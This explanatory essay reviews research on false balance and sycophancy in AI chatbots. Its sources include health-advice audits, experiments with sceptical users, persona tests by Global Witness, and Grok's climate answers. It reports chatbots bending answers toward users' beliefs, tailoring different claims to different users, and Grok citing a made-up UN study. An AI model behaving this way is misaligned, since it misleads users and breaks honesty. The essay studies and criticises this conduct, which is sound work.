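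The audit probably overstates the problem in everyday use, because Tiller and colleagues designed the prompts to push the chatbots towards bad advice. In HealthDay's report, Tiller defends this design by pointing out that people who believe in raw milk already put that belief into their searches. That is fair, but the audit doesn't show what share of real questions are slanted this way.

The answers also date from February 2025. A year later OpenAI retired GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

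The press release reports that Grok gave significantly more highly problematic answers than expected ("29/50; 58%"), but the 29 probably includes the somewhat problematic answers. If all 29 were highly problematic, the other four chatbots would have had only 20 between them, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that overall quality did not differ significantly.

The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. One possible reason is that models can learn from the many rebuttals of vaccine myths that doctors and health agencies have published, but have far fewer rebuttals of claims about sports supplements to learn from.

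### Sceptical users

A user who doubts the science might push a chatbot towards false balance even with an ordinary question. Cheon tested this on three small open models, using questions about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Some concerned established facts, and others presented a myth as the user's own opinion. Cheon kept each question the same and varied what the user said about it, from nothing to concern, mild scepticism or strong scepticism. The paper reports 135,000 responses, although its own breakdown (three models, three subjects and 22,500 conditions) multiplies to 202,500.

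A judge model scored each response for false balance from 0 to 3. The scores stayed close to zero whatever the user said. Because such a coarse scale could hide small changes, Cheon also measured how often the responses used three kinds of wording: assertions of the consensus, hedges, and constructions typical of false balance.

On climate, strong scepticism from users roughly tripled Llama's rate of assertive wording, from 0.066 to 0.185. Qwen's rate rose by 0.054 and Mistral's hardly changed. Llama's hedging and false-balance wording did not change significantly. A second judge compared Llama's responses to neutral and strongly sceptical users in pairs, and rated the response to the sceptic more assertive in 63.6% of pairs. Users who only expressed concern had almost no effect on any model, so Llama was responding to doubt in particular.

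Vaccines were different. These are the changes in Llama's assertive wording between a neutral and a strongly sceptical user:

| Type of question | Climate | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Established facts | +0.112 | +0.049 |
| Myths the user believes | +0.133 | −0.050 |

Llama rebutted vaccine myths less firmly when the user was sceptical. Cheon considers this the study's most consequential result, because bad vaccine advice can do serious harm. But Llama could have used less assertive wording without accepting the myths or presenting them as equal to the science. The published significance test covers facts and myths together, and it uses a score that adds hedges and false-balance wording and subtracts assertions. On climate, each step up in scepticism lowered Llama's score by 0.046. On vaccines the slope was 0.051 higher, so the score rose by only 0.005 per step. Qwen's assertive wording on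 vaccine facts, however, rose about as much as it had on climate.

Measuring wording also misses some false balance. Tiller and colleagues would count an answer as false balance if it called alternative cancer treatments unproven and then listed six of them, even though such an answer may contain no hedge and no "both sides" phrase.

In longer conversations, Llama's average assertiveness score barely changed after five turns of growing scepticism, going from 2.63 to 2.54. However, the score fell by 0.38 on established facts and rose by 0.50 on myths. Cheon used few questions in this part and warns against treating the sizes of these changes as precise.

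*Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon's paper, covers only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, but larger models have done well on similar material. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* reports that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 consistently rejected eleven vaccine myths under two descriptions of the user. When the user was described as a convinced believer, the answers became harder to read but stayed accurate. Both studies used widely known myths, and Tiller's chatbots performed best on vaccines. Low rates of false balance on these subjects are therefore a poor guide to how chatbots answer questions about diet or stem cells.

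### Answers that take the user's side

Some chatbots agree with sceptics, which is a different fault from false balance. In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) gave six models 160 prompts, ten times each. A typical prompt stated a belief, such as that gravity does not make objects fall towards Earth, then asked whether it does. The researchers conclude that models adapt their answers to a prompt's framing, even on factual subjects.

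Some of that effect comes from the model following instructions. Half of the prompts included an instruction to concentrate on evidence for or against the user's view before answering yes or no, which is close to assigning a stance. The other half only mentioned the user's belief, so they are a fairer test of whether an opinion alone changes the model's answer.

The study also shows how easily a measure of balance can confuse questions of fact with questions of opinion. Adas and colleagues label any answer that commits to neither yes nor no "balanced reasoning". They list the human cause of climate change among their opinion-based topics, next to abortion and freedom of speech. A non-committal answer would get the same label on abortion, where it may be appropriate, as on the human cause of climate change, where it would be false balance.

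The campaign group Global Witness tested chatbots with a fuller description of the user. The Nerve reports that the group's researchers posed as two people and asked Grok, ChatGPT and Meta AI about climate. "April Peters" trusted scientists and mainstream news, and got reasonably reliable information from all three. "Harry Smith" was a vaccine sceptic who disliked scientists. Meta AI gave him broadly the same answers as April, but Grok and ChatGPT gave him very different ones. Grok recommended "climate truth-tellers" to him and made up a United Nations study.

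Tests that look for false balance in single answers can miss a chatbot that gives different explanations to different users. If a chatbot blamed global warming on the sun when talking to sceptics and on human activity when talking to everyone else, it would never present the two explanations as equals. Its answers would still mislead, and each user would see only one of them.

### Grok and climate change

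The best-known case of apparent false balance in a commercial chatbot also involves Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2025 the climate scientist Andrew Dessler asked it whether climate change is an urgent threat to the planet. According to Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*, Grok cited findings from the US agencies NASA and NOAA, then contrasted them with the claims of people who play down the danger. It told a reporter who asked the same question that the threat's immediacy "depends on perspective, geography, and timeframe". A few days later, Grok added that neither "we're all gonna die" nor "it's all a hoax" holds up. ChatGPT and Gemini both answered yes to the question of whether climate change is an urgent threat.

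Neither slogan is accurate, but one is an outright rejection of the science and the other is an exaggeration of it. Pairing them wrongly suggests that the two camps are equally mistaken and that the truth lies halfway between them.

Dessler's question is a difficult test because it is partly about values. How urgent a threat is depends on what people want to protect and how soon. Maxwell Boykoff made a similar point about the word "serious" in 2008. Grok also cited Bjørn Lomborg's argument that adapting to warming costs less than drastic cuts in emissions, an argument that concerns policy more than physics.

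Better evidence of a factual problem comes from Théo Alves Da Costa, president of the French nonprofit Data for Good. He said that Grok made misleading claims about 10% of the time and that the other major models didn't. Some of those claims wrongly attributed climate change to natural variability or solar cycles, although the question of its cause is settled. Scientific American doesn't explain how he got the 10% figure.

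The cause of Grok's answers is uncertain. Grok itself was the source of the explanation, often repeated in accounts of the case, that xAI had tuned it to be neutral. When the reporter asked about the change in tone, Grok wrote that xAI had taken steps to make it "politically neutral" after criticism of its progressive-leaning answers. A chatbot has no reliable access to the reasons for its own training and may be repeating news coverage or producing a plausible guess. xAI did not respond to the reporter. Dessler similarly suggested that xAI had programmed Grok to give "both sides" answers, which NCSE's *What We're Up Against* describes as speculation. Another possible cause is that Grok draws on posts from X, where climate denial is common.

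xAI kept changing Grok afterwards. In July 2025 it added a public instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", and Grok then posted antisemitic comments, as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, recounts. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) summarises a New York Times analysis of thousands of Grok's answers, which found that they shifted with Musk's interventions. Neither account says whether the climate answers improved. They do show that a company can change a chatbot's answers within days, so an audit of one version may not describe the next.

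### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies publish guidelines that treat settled and contested questions differently. In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to answer factual questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" with the position that has the strongest scientific support. On moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the models should generally explain the laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance. Fundamental human rights are an exception, so a model should say plainly that slavery is wrong. The Model Spec also warns against "false neutrality" where no valid opposing view exists. For example, a model should answer yes to "Should tall people be allowed to play sports?" instead of beginning by calling the question complex.

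When a topic has several perspectives, the model should give the strongest arguments for each and divide its attention according to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". Those two standards can conflict on a scientific question, since a view with many supporters may have almost no evidence behind it. The separate rule for factual questions implies that evidence should take priority, but this isn't stated in the sentence about dividing attention.

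Users and developers can override these defaults. A user can request a one-sided essay, and a developer can have the model answer as, for example, an opponent of affirmative action. The text dates from October 2025. OpenAI has since updated it, and lists clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises among the August 2026 changes. That guidance could change answers to requests that start from a doubtful assumption, like the one about alternatives to chemotherapy.

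Anthropic relies more on judgement than on rules for each type of question. Under its constitution, Claude should give several perspectives only where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, and should not give help that is "watered-down, hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt". Separately, Anthropic has trained Claude since early 2024 towards a set of character traits, which include discussing political topics as objectively and fairly as possible and avoiding strong partisan stances.

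That trait suits questions about compulsory voting but could cause trouble on global warming, where the question is scientific but the public dispute is political. If training rewarded answers for avoiding partisan stances and treated "humans are the main cause" as a partisan stance, it would teach false balance. The words "as objectively" count against false balance, so the result depends on how the training process classifies the question. Even-handedness tests might not reveal such a mistake because they don't score truth.

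Guidelines describe how a company wants its models to behave, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may fall short of its constitution. Only tests of the models can show how far their behaviour departs from the guidelines.

### Counting false balance and explaining it

An audit can measure how often chatbots give false balance in ordinary use, but only if its questions resemble the ones people ask. Suppose a chatbot gives false balance on 20% of leading questions and 2% of neutral ones. An audit made up entirely of leading questions would report 20%. If only a tenth of real questions are leading, users would meet false balance in 3.8% of answers:

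0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2% = 3.8%

None of the studies above drew a random sample from real conversations, so none of them provides the second number.

Audits are even less suited to finding causes. Commercial chatbots differ in their training data, the behaviour their developers rewarded, their hidden instructions and whether they search the web. When Grok and Gemini answer the same question differently, any of these differences could be the reason. To find out whether an instruction to be neutral caused Grok's answers, someone would have to run the same version of Grok with and without that instruction.

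Controlled experiments make this kind of comparison. Taubenfeld and colleagues showed that training a model on partisan answers moved all of its simulated debaters toward the same partisan side. Cheon changed only the user's remarks, so those remarks caused the differences in Llama's wording.

Cheon also looked for a cause inside the models. A simple classifier used their internal activity to tell whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical, with 100% accuracy for Llama and Qwen and 72% for Mistral. Cheon takes the lower figure as a sign that Mistral stayed steady only because it barely registered the scepticism. But the sceptical prompts contained different words from the neutral ones, and the classifier may have detected those words rather than a representation of the user's attitude. When Cheon replaced part of Llama's internal activity with activity from the neutral prompt, the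 neutral behaviour returned for half of the questions, a result that could be due to chance (p = .39).

A study could combine an experiment with an audit by putting Tiller's questions to one model twice, first directly and then through a two-sided procedure, and having the same experts grade both sets of answers. The direct answers about vaccine myths would probably be good already, so the procedure could do little except add false balance. Nutrition would be a more interesting test because the direct answers would contain real mistakes for the procedure to correct.
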